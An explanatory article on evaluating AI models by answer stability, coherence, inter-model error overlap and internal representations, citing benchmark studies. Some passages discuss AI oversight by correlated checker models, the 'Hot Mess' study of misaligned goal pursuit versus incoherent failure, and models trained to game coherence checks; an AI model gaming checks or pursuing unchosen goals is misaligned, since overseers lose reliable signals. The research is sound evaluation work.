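# Comparing AI models by the coherence of their answers, their agreement with each other and their internal representations

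## What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers and developers usually compare AI models by running them on a benchmark: a fixed set of test questions, images or other inputs, together with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or image is an item. Every model gets the same items, the rule marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the mean of the marks is the model's accuracy. With sᵢ for the mark on item i out of n,

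accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Leaderboards typically rank models by accuracy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits benchmarking into three choices: which items to include, how to score each one, and how to combine the scores. Accuracy is the result of making the simplest choice each time, which means including every item, marking each answer right or wrong, and taking the mean.

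Most of what an accuracy score leaves out is lost when the marks for individual questions are combined. Suppose models X and Y each answer eight of ten questions correctly, and X misses questions 9 and 10. If Y misses the same two, it can't help correct X's mistakes. If Y misses questions 1 and 2 instead, at least one model is right on every question, and their marks differ on the four questions that one of them missed. Both models score 80% in either case. When both miss the same question, comparing their answers reveals a problem only if they picked different wrong options.

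Some overlap arises by chance. If each model's two misses fell at random among the ten questions, the models would share neither miss 62% of the time, one miss 36% of the time and both misses 2% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, so even unrelated models tend to share more misses than this. Ten questions are also too few for a real comparison. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) suggests at least ten failures per model, because with one to three errors each, an overlap of 0% or 100% can occur by chance.

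### Near-equal scores in practice

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the 1,348 language models in its sample from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They score 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, which is a difference of seven correct answers out of 5,761. Yet OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B does better on questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug Llama-3-70B does better on logical deduction with three objects.

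Reporting a separate score for each task would reveal that difference but miss others. Two variants of the Mistral 7B model score 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous edits to names. One leads by about 30 percentage points on items whose correct answer is A, and the other leads by about 35 points on items whose correct answer is C. Part of this difference may come from a bias toward certain letters, which has little to do with humour. These examples are hand-picked and the models are old, so they show that averaging can hide large differences, but not how often it does.

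Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give a better idea of how often upgrades change results on individual questions, and for much newer models. They put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out sampling noise. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, with 17% of the problems reliably better and 6% reliably worse. On an instruction-following benchmark, the average rose by only 1.9 points, but 11.3% of the items improved and 8.3% got worse. All nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark showed both gains and losses. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models' scores could still rise or fall,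 so the shares would probably be smaller on easier questions.

### Three other comparisons

One alternative to measuring accuracy is to check whether a single model's answers agree with each other. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when an evaluator repeats, rewords or reformats a question. Coherence means that its answers to different questions don't contradict each other. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50% is incoherent, even if it gives the same two numbers every time. Even a model that is both consistent and coherent can give wrong answers.

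Inter-model agreement is how often two or more models give the same answer, or succeed and fail together, on the same items. Raw agreement rises with accuracy even when the models are unrelated. For example, two such models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items. Error consistency corrects for the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure into CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

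The remaining comparison is of how the models organise inputs internally. Two models organise inputs alike if inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Following an input through a network shows what "close" means here.

### From input to answer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list on to the next layer. That new list is the layer's representation of the input. In the notation of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the main survey of the field, a network with L layers is

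f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

where the first layer, f⁽¹⁾, acts first. Feeding N inputs through the network up to some layer gives a table with N rows, one for each input, and D columns, one for each neuron in that layer. Two inputs are close if their rows contain similar numbers. The pattern of distances among all the rows is the representational geometry. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* offers a picture of it in which cars cluster near other cars and animals near animals.

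The last step in a language model converts the final representation into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the answer probabilities are the probabilities of the available options. They carry more information than the chosen option does. Goel and colleagues describe two models that assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 to the same option, so both choose it but with very different confidence. Two other models might split their probability between two options 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.51 to 0.49, and so choose different options even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

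The model generates text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how random it is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay as they are. At T = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top option approaches one.

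The temperature setting, which evaluators can set to zero to try to get one fixed answer from each model, is disappearing. The three models that Xu and Wu tested do not accept a temperature, and OpenRouter (2026), a service that sells access to many companies' models, tells its users that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. Evaluators can learn how much such models' answers vary only by asking the same question repeatedly.

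### Functional and representational similarity

Klabunde and colleagues divide the measures into two groups. Functional similarity is similarity of outputs, and representational similarity is similarity of the representations inside.

Outputs are much easier to compare than internal representations because they have a shared meaning, so option B is the same answer whichever model gives it. But neuron 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, and rotating a table of representations changes nearly every number in it while preserving every distance between inputs. Anyone who designs a representational measure therefore has to decide which differences to ignore, and designers have made different choices. The survey, which Klabunde and colleagues published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in May 2025, lists 36 representational measures. Its half on functional measures, which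 compare outputs, covers only classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list, and not free-form text.

Similarity in outputs is only loosely tied to similarity in representations. If two models' outputs clearly differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But models can reach the same outputs from quite different representations. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make a related point with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same list. They conclude that similar errors are necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient. Agreement also depends on which inputs the evaluator used, since two models may agree on an easy set simply because it is easy, and disagree on unusual inputs.

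### Access and answer keys

What an evaluator can measure depends on what the developer exposes.

| Comparison | What the evaluator needs | Answer key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Text output, or published scores | Yes, for whoever does the scoring |
| Consistency | Text output from repeated or reworded questions | No |
| Coherence | Text output on logically linked questions | No |
| Raw agreement on answers | Each model's answer to every item | No |
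| Error consistency | Each model's right/wrong mark on every item | Yes |
| CAPA | Each model's answer to every item, preferably with answer probabilities | Yes, for the chance correction |
| Representational similarity | Internal activations | No |

Evaluators can get text output from nearly any model, including those that a company offers only through an API (an interface for sending questions to a model that runs on the company's computers). Results for individual items are harder to get unless the evaluator runs the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, which places many benchmarks on one scale, uses average scores because many of those benchmarks have no public item-level data. Goel and colleagues urge developers to release predictions for each item alongside the scores.

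Answer probabilities are available even less often. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message that the company's reasoning models do not support them, though GPT-5.1 returned some. CAPA can be calculated without them by giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the rest 0, but this loses the information about confidence.

Reading a model's internal activations generally requires open weights, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters. Even then, language models are hard to compare because they split the same text into different numbers of tokens and so produce different numbers of rows of activations. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, which compared 11 open models of roughly seven billion parameters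 each. They used fixed prompts and took only the last layer's representation of the final token, where every model is about to predict what comes next.

### Origins

The agreement measures come from statistics developed for human raters. When two doctors classify the same patients, some of their verdicts will match by luck, and Scott in 1955 and Cohen in 1960 published coefficients that discount such matches. Geirhos and colleagues applied Cohen's coefficient to the errors of image-recognition networks and people. They also drew on the psychologist David Green, who had argued that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli. Green expected accuracy to become a poor measure once models of perception improved. Their results supported his view. The networks' errors fell on the same images more consistently than people's did, while on two of the sets of altered images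 the coefficient between networks and people was close to zero.

Representational comparison came from neuroscience, where researchers had the same problem of mismatched numbers, because the columns of data from a brain recording do not correspond to those from a computer model. In 2008 Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tabulates the distances between all pairs of stimuli separately for each system and then correlates the two tables. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea of comparing such tables, and in 2019 *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), which became one of the most common measures for neural networks.

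### The order of work

An evaluator should first decide which claim to test, because the claim determines what to measure. For example, a company that wants a second model to check the first model's answers needs evidence that the second seldom fails where the first does. Testing this requires marking both models' answers right or wrong on the same items, and a score for representational similarity would not be relevant.

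The choice of test items also affects the comparison. Items that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, don't show how the models differ. Xu and Wu screened 30 items from each candidate benchmark, looking for those that at least one of their three models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. They found two in the widely used MMLU-Pro and 21 in the hard portion of Omni-MATH. Subject matter also affects the results. In the comparison of 11 open models, GPT-J looked much like the others on commonsense sentences, by one of the measures, but stood out on programming tasks.

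The evaluator then collects several responses per item from each model, using the same wording and settings for all of them. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across their nine combinations, but when they drew a single answer per model, only 207 of those changes showed up as a flip in the right direction.

An accuracy score is relatively quick to compute, but the result can depend on the marking rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score dropped by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when small formatting errors were ignored.

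The result then has to be compared with a null model, an assumption about what the scores would look like without the relationship being tested. Xu and Wu built theirs by shuffling the version labels on the responses 1,000 times and rerunning the whole classification each time. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, so the changes in the real data were very unlikely to be noise. Comparisons of representations also need a null model. Maria Brbic, one of the researchers behind the EPFL work, points out that if two random models already look similar on a measure, it may be picking up a mathematical baseline.

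A score well above the null model is evidence of a relationship but does not identify its cause. Madhyastha notes that overlapping errors could come from common training data, similar architectures or the difficulty of the task. The Mistral example adds another possible cause, a shared tendency to choose one option letter. The company looking for a checker can act on the overlap without knowing which cause is responsible, as long as its test items resemble the work it wants checked. A researcher who wants to claim that two models solve problems in the same way has to rule out the other explanations.

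## Measuring whether a model's answers are stable

The simplest test of stability is to ask a model the same question several times, word for word, and count how often its answer changes. The evaluator can then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and check whether the answer changes more often than with repetition alone. Neither test needs an answer key, so stability is a tempting substitute for accuracy when nobody knows the right answers or when finding them is expensive.

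### Changing a question without changing its answer

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, applied ten kinds of change to questions about finance, with three variants for each. Six of the ten would work in most subjects:

- repeating the question (they also varied the instructions on how to reason)
- rewording the question
- shuffling the answer options
- relabelling the options, for example from A, B and C to X, Y and Z
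- inserting plausible but irrelevant text
- translating the question into Spanish, French or German

An evaluator who shuffles or relabels the options has to convert the answers back before comparing them. If "bonds" was option B in the original and is option D in the variant, a model that chooses B and then D has given the same answer. Other changes are supposed to alter the answer, such as when Zhang and colleagues also negated questions, and a model that understands the negation should change its answer.

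A faulty variant can make a stable model look unstable, so Zhang and colleagues had one model write the variants and another check them. The second model approved 98.8% of the variants.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose a model answers a question n times, and nₖ of those answers are option k. Repeat agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match:

repeat agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

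If three of five answers are B and two are C, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the share of matching pairs is (3×2 + 2×1) / (5×4) = 0.40. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this measure to models that turn written requirements into logical formulas. It counts two formulas as the same answer if they are equivalent, even if they look different. Evaluators need a rule like this to count matches among any free-form answers.

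Zhang and colleagues used a score based on entropy, H, which measures how spread out the answers are. With pₖ for the share of answers that are option k,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

consistency = 1 − H / log n

Their sets usually contained four answers, one to the original question and three to its variants. Only five splits are possible with four answers:

| Split of four answers | Repeat agreement | Entropy score |
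| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3–1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2–2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entropy score depends on the number of answers as well as on the model. An even split between two options scores 0.50 with four answers but 0.80 with 32, because log n grows while H stays the same. Entropy scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. Repeat agreement doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is the same for any number of answers.

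### How many answers to collect

If a model gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time, three repetitions will all match about 73% of the time, so the evaluator will usually miss the instability. Ten repetitions will all match 35% of the time, and thirty only 4%. Three repetitions are too few to show which questions are unstable, but they can be enough to estimate average stability over several hundred questions, because the errors for individual questions largely cancel out.

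The number of times researchers repeat each question varies a lot. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used ten repetitions of each multiple-choice question and required at least nine identical answers. Xu and Wu used 50 repetitions so they could detect changes on single questions.

Testing the effect of rewording is harder, since two batches of answers will differ by chance even if the wording makes no difference. If a model is right 60% of the time under both wordings, and the evaluator collects 20 answers to each, the two observed success rates will typically differ by about 15 percentage points. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can serve as a measure of competence in philosophy, subtracts this noise:

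corrected difference = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ) / n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the model's average scores under the two wordings, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the variances of those scores, and n is the number of answers per wording, which Oesterheld sets between 20 and 40. The result can be negative for a single question, so it is mainly useful as an average. Oesterheld then divides it by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset. Without that step, a model that gave everything the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

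### Interface and search settings

A chat app and an API can give different answers even when both run the same model, because the app adds its own instructions, moderation and other software. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions about social bias and safety through both the app and the API, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each condition. Depending on the benchmark and condition, between 6.4% and 21.2% of questions got at least two different answers.

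Search also changed whether the API or the chat app scored higher. On the safety questions, the API scored 88.5% and the chat app 85.9% with search off. With search on, the API fell to 80.6% and the chat app to 84.4%. An evaluator who tested one model through its app and another through an API could easily mistake gaps of this size for a difference between the models.

Encarnación and colleagues also checked whether the route, API or chat, affected the answers beyond ordinary randomness. On the safety questions without search, two API answers to the same question differed 4.3% of the time, two chat answers differed 8.2% of the time, and an API answer and a chat answer differed 10.3% of the time. If the route had made no difference, all three figures would have been about equal. Evaluators can use the same check for any other setting they suspect of affecting the results.

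Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) report a much larger effect in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. They showed models eye charts on which every symbol is a letter E turned in one of four directions. When the prompt no longer included a rule for working out the direction, Claude's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 50.1% through the API but rose by 8.3 percentage points in the chat app's default mode. The API figures come from an earlier evaluation, so something besides the interface may have changed.

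Evaluators should therefore hold settings such as the kind of access, web search and reasoning mode fixed across models. It also helps to collect all the answers quickly, because companies update their products. Encarnación and colleagues collected theirs within a week.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B both score 60% on ten questions with two options each. A is always right on six questions and always wrong on the other four. B is right 60% of the time on every question. A always repeats its answer, so its repeat agreement is 100%. Two of B's answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, so its repeat agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

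Asking B each question 11 times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy to about 75%, and asking 101 times would raise it to about 98%. This method would not change A's accuracy, and it would lower B's if B were right less than half the time.

Statisticians describe the difference by splitting error into bias and variance. Mark a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and let p be the model's success rate on a question. The average squared distance between its mark and a perfect mark of 1 is then

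error = bias² + variance

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Bias is the distance between the model's average mark and 1, and variance measures how widely individual marks spread around that average. B's error of 0.40 on each question splits into 0.16 from squared bias and 0.24 from variance. A has no variance on any question, so its average error of 0.40 comes entirely from bias.

Error incoherence is total variance divided by total error, which is 0% for A and 60% for B. It measures the share of a model's error that comes from variation in its answers, so it can rise while the model becomes more stable. If B's accuracy improved to 90% on every question, its repeat agreement would rise from 52% to 82%, but its error incoherence would also rise, from 60% to 90%. B would make far fewer errors, but a larger share of them would come from variation.

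### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) proposed using error incoherence to study how advanced AI systems might fail. Consistent pursuit of the wrong goal would show up as bias, while failures that differed each time would show up as variance. The researchers compared failures of the second kind to industrial accidents. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

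The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025 and well behind today's models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. Models generally answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they answered three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question, so the variance includes the effect of the examples as well as the randomness of sampling.

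For the multiple-choice results, the researchers mainly used a logarithmic version of the bias-variance split, which led to conclusions similar to those from the squared version. They also let the Claude and OpenAI models give a probability for each option instead of picking one, so a model could indicate uncertainty without switching between answers. For SWE-bench, they applied the squared version to the pass or fail result of each software test.

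**Reasoning length.** Error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error incoherence was considerably higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they used the number of actions instead of reasoning length.

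In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Error incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

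**Ensembling.** The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. In the example above, averaging four of B's answers would cut its variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and its error incoherence from 60% to 27%. Averaging is less practical when an AI agent takes actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

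### The dispute over the study

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objected to both the paper's measure and its conclusions. RobertM argued that readers would take "incoherence", the term in the paper's original version, in its ordinary sense, even though a highly capable model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as very incoherent. RobertM also pointed out that larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 had lower error incoherence in four of the five difficulty groups, and argued that none of the experiments supported predictions about superintelligent AI.

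The researchers accepted part of this. One replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but stood by the paper. He noted that more intelligent systems had more incoherent errors in two of the three settings in its main comparison. But one of those settings is a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence or coherence. The other is the optimiser experiment, whose largest model had about five million parameters. The evidence on size is mixed for language models, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent in their revised blog post.

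The same post describes the link with reasoning length as their most robust finding, but the cause of the link is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, and it could produce the pattern even when accuracy is equal.

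The study has some evidence that longer reasoning doesn't itself cause the scatter. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that variance can have several causes, such as a model losing track of an earlier instruction or never looking for a missing fact. It suggests repeating the relevant information just before the model decides, to see which errors disappear, but reports no results.

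### Stable answers can be wrong

Unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers ran each task ten times and accepted the most common answer only if a set share of the runs agreed on it. The error rate among accepted answers fell steadily as they raised that share.

The finance study shows how much error such a filter can leave. Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four datasets, three of professional exam questions and one of calculations from financial tables, and tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on them. They counted each question under each kind of change as one observation, and called it consistent if its entropy score was at least 0.8.

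| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The odds of error were about 8.2 times as high for inconsistent observations as for consistent ones. But 60% of the errors came from consistent observations, because these made up 90% of the 23,170 observations. Discarding the inconsistent ones would cut the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. The 2,014 errors come from at most 800 different questions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

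Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.00 only reduced consistent errors from 5.24% to 5.05% of observations. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold, but the scoring formula explains much of why the change is so small. With four answers, no score is possible between 0.59 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.8 already requires all four to match.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, all three variants produced the same wrong answer. The share was 100% when the options were shuffled or relabeled, or when the wrong ones were reworded. These errors resemble model A's, and asking again wouldn't remove them. The 77.7% figure may be too low, since about 1,170 of the 1,213 cases had a perfect consistency score, which should mean identical answers.

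Consistent errors made up 48% of errors on the easiest exam but 83% on the calculations. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small sample with known answers before relying on a consistency filter in a new field.

Comparing answers with the other model would have caught some of these errors but not all. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were wrong on 282 and consistently wrong on 159. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 45 errors. Some items may simply be harder than others, which could account for part of the excess, so the excess doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

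The eye-chart study has a more extreme case. On four of its charts, every E points the same way, so a consistent model should give all 61 symbols the same label. Wasif and colleagues measured how often models did this, which tests consistency within a single response, not across repeated runs. Gemini in its fast mode did it in 96% of trials, but its accuracy across the study was only 43%. It read the right-facing chart well but got almost every symbol wrong on the charts facing up and down. GPT, the best model, was 100% consistent and 97% accurate in the same mode, so consistency hardly separated it from Gemini, the worst.

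Consistency is also a weak guide to which model is more competent. Oesterheld had 32 models rate critiques of arguments, including pairs that differed only in wording. Models that rated the critiques more accurately tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.38, and it dropped to 0.19 when Oesterheld included one extreme outlier. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano alone, the correlation was 0.24. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and relatively weak model, was among the most consistent.

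### When less than perfect consistency is the target

An evaluator would normally want a model to give the same correct answer to a factual question every time, but some uses require variation. One commenter on RobertM's post said a perfectly consistent model would be largely useless for creative writing. Companies that use models to simulate survey respondents also need answers that vary as much as people's do.

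*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human respondents. In a personality survey that included some items twice, people gave the same answer both times about 73% of the time. The models ranged from 54% for Qwen3.8-27B to 99% for Gemma 4 31B, and seven of the nine were more consistent than people. On reworded questions about values, people gave matching answers about 85% of the time, while eight of the models always did.

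People also respond to details that a stability test treats as irrelevant. When researchers reversed the order of the options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one of the answers fell by about 4.4 points. The same change moved GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points and Mistral Small by 10.6. Both are errors in a simulated survey, where the goal is to match the human shift. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore score each model by its distance from the human rate, so a model scores worse if it is either too consistent or too variable.

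## Testing whether a model's answers fit together

To test a model for coherence, an evaluator picks questions whose answers constrain each other and checks whether the model's answers are consistent. The evaluator doesn't need an answer key, because if two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong.

Factual questions can supply such constraints. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had models compare points on a line or a plane and reason about family trees. All the smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two strong reasoning models of the time, sometimes contradicted themselves. But coherence tests are most useful when there is no right answer to check against, either because it isn't known yet, as in forecasting, or because none exists, as with questions about preferences.

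### Forecasts that have to add up

An event either happens or doesn't, so a model's forecast for the event and its forecast for the opposite should sum to one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this and nine similar rules into automated checks. Four of them are:

| Check | Forecasts the model gives | What they must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
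| Negation | P; not P | The two sum to 1 |
| Consequence | P; Q, where P implies Q | P is no more likely than Q |
| Or | P; Q; P or Q | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum |
| Conditional | P; Q if P happens; P and Q | The first times the second equals the third |

For example, a model that gives a candidate a 50% chance of being nominated, and a 60% chance of winning if nominated, has to put the chance of both at 30%.

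Scoring a negation check by how far the two forecasts' sum is from one treats very different mistakes alike. Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. But in the second pair, the 0.89 implies odds of about 8 to 1 that the event will happen, while the 0.01 implies odds of 99 to 1.

Paleka and colleagues instead calculate how much a trader could earn from the contradiction without risk. Suppose a bookmaker posts the model's forecasts as prices and lets a trader change them. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ dollars if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logs.

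Let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they sum to one. The total profit from the two trades is then

2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the event happens

2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the trader's guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

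p / (1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)]

and putting this p back into either line gives the violation:

violation = −2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, p / (1 − p) is √1.5, or about 1.22, so the trader's price is about 0.55. The violation is −2 log(√0.30 + √0.20), or about 0.010, which means the trader makes about a cent whatever happens. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a violation of about 0.057, more than five times as large. Any pair that sums to one gives zero.

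Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the violation is at least 0.01. Since every check produces a guaranteed profit in the same units, they can also add up violations across all ten checks. A second measure divides the discrepancy by the noise expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running a limited number of simulations.

### Do coherent forecasters forecast better?

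To find out, Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and on 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The researchers knew the outcomes, but the models' training data ended before the events. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger arbitrage violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

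| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The second measure did better when combined across checks, correlating with the models' Brier scores at 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on the college questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, correlated with those scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined checks were therefore a somewhat better indicator of forecasting skill than a general benchmark, and the conditional check was a much better one. But the correlation for the negation check, the simplest and most intuitive of the ten, had the wrong sign on the news questions. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the researchers had left out any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

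Some of the violations probably have little to do with logic. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites, but it also failed 56% of the checks in which the second question only reworded the first. A model whose forecasts change that much with the wording will fail negation checks even if it handles negation perfectly. Averaging repeated forecasts for each question before running the checks would remove the random variation, but not the effect of the wording.

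Making forecasts coherent doesn't seem to make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's prices, such as the 0.55 in the example above. This reduced violations on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably reduce them on other checks or improve the Brier scores. This is possible because a forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge of the subject. A developer who trained a model to pass these checks could therefore make them useless as a guide to accuracy.

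Consistency checks may be most useful for questions that take years to resolve. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 such checks on questions due to resolve by 2028.

### From choices to a utility function

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, in which the model must pick one of two outcomes or tasks. In this literature, a model "prefers" A to B if it picks A more often, whether or not it wants anything.

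Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. When they are, a researcher can assign every option a number, called its utility, such that the model prefers whichever option has the higher number. Because models don't choose the same way every time, researchers fit the utilities to choice frequencies. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

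where u_A and u_B are the two utilities. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of one gives 73%, and a difference of three gives 95%. The older Thurstone model works in much the same way but assumes normally distributed noise.

Cycles can be counted without fitting anything. Three options form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the researcher has compared every pair among n options, and option i beat wᵢ of the others,

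number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Five options with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins contain 10 − 9 = 1 cycle, formed by the three options with one win each. A model with no preferences should have roughly 25% of its triples in cycles, as it would if it flipped a coin for each choice.

Cycle counts don't reflect how often the model made each choice. A stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, uses these rates. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. There is no cycle, but the last figure is 20 points below the minimum. A model with fixed utilities and noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every option would always satisfy the condition, because the utility difference between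 A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

### Does coherence grow with capability?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences fit together. They gave models forced choices between outcomes as varied as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, then fitted utilities to the choices. They reported that the models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They took this as evidence that models develop value systems of their own, which would matter for safety because nobody chose those values.

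Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend using choices with consequences. They tested 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to start on whichever task they picked. One set of tasks was Quora-style questions, and the other came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles.

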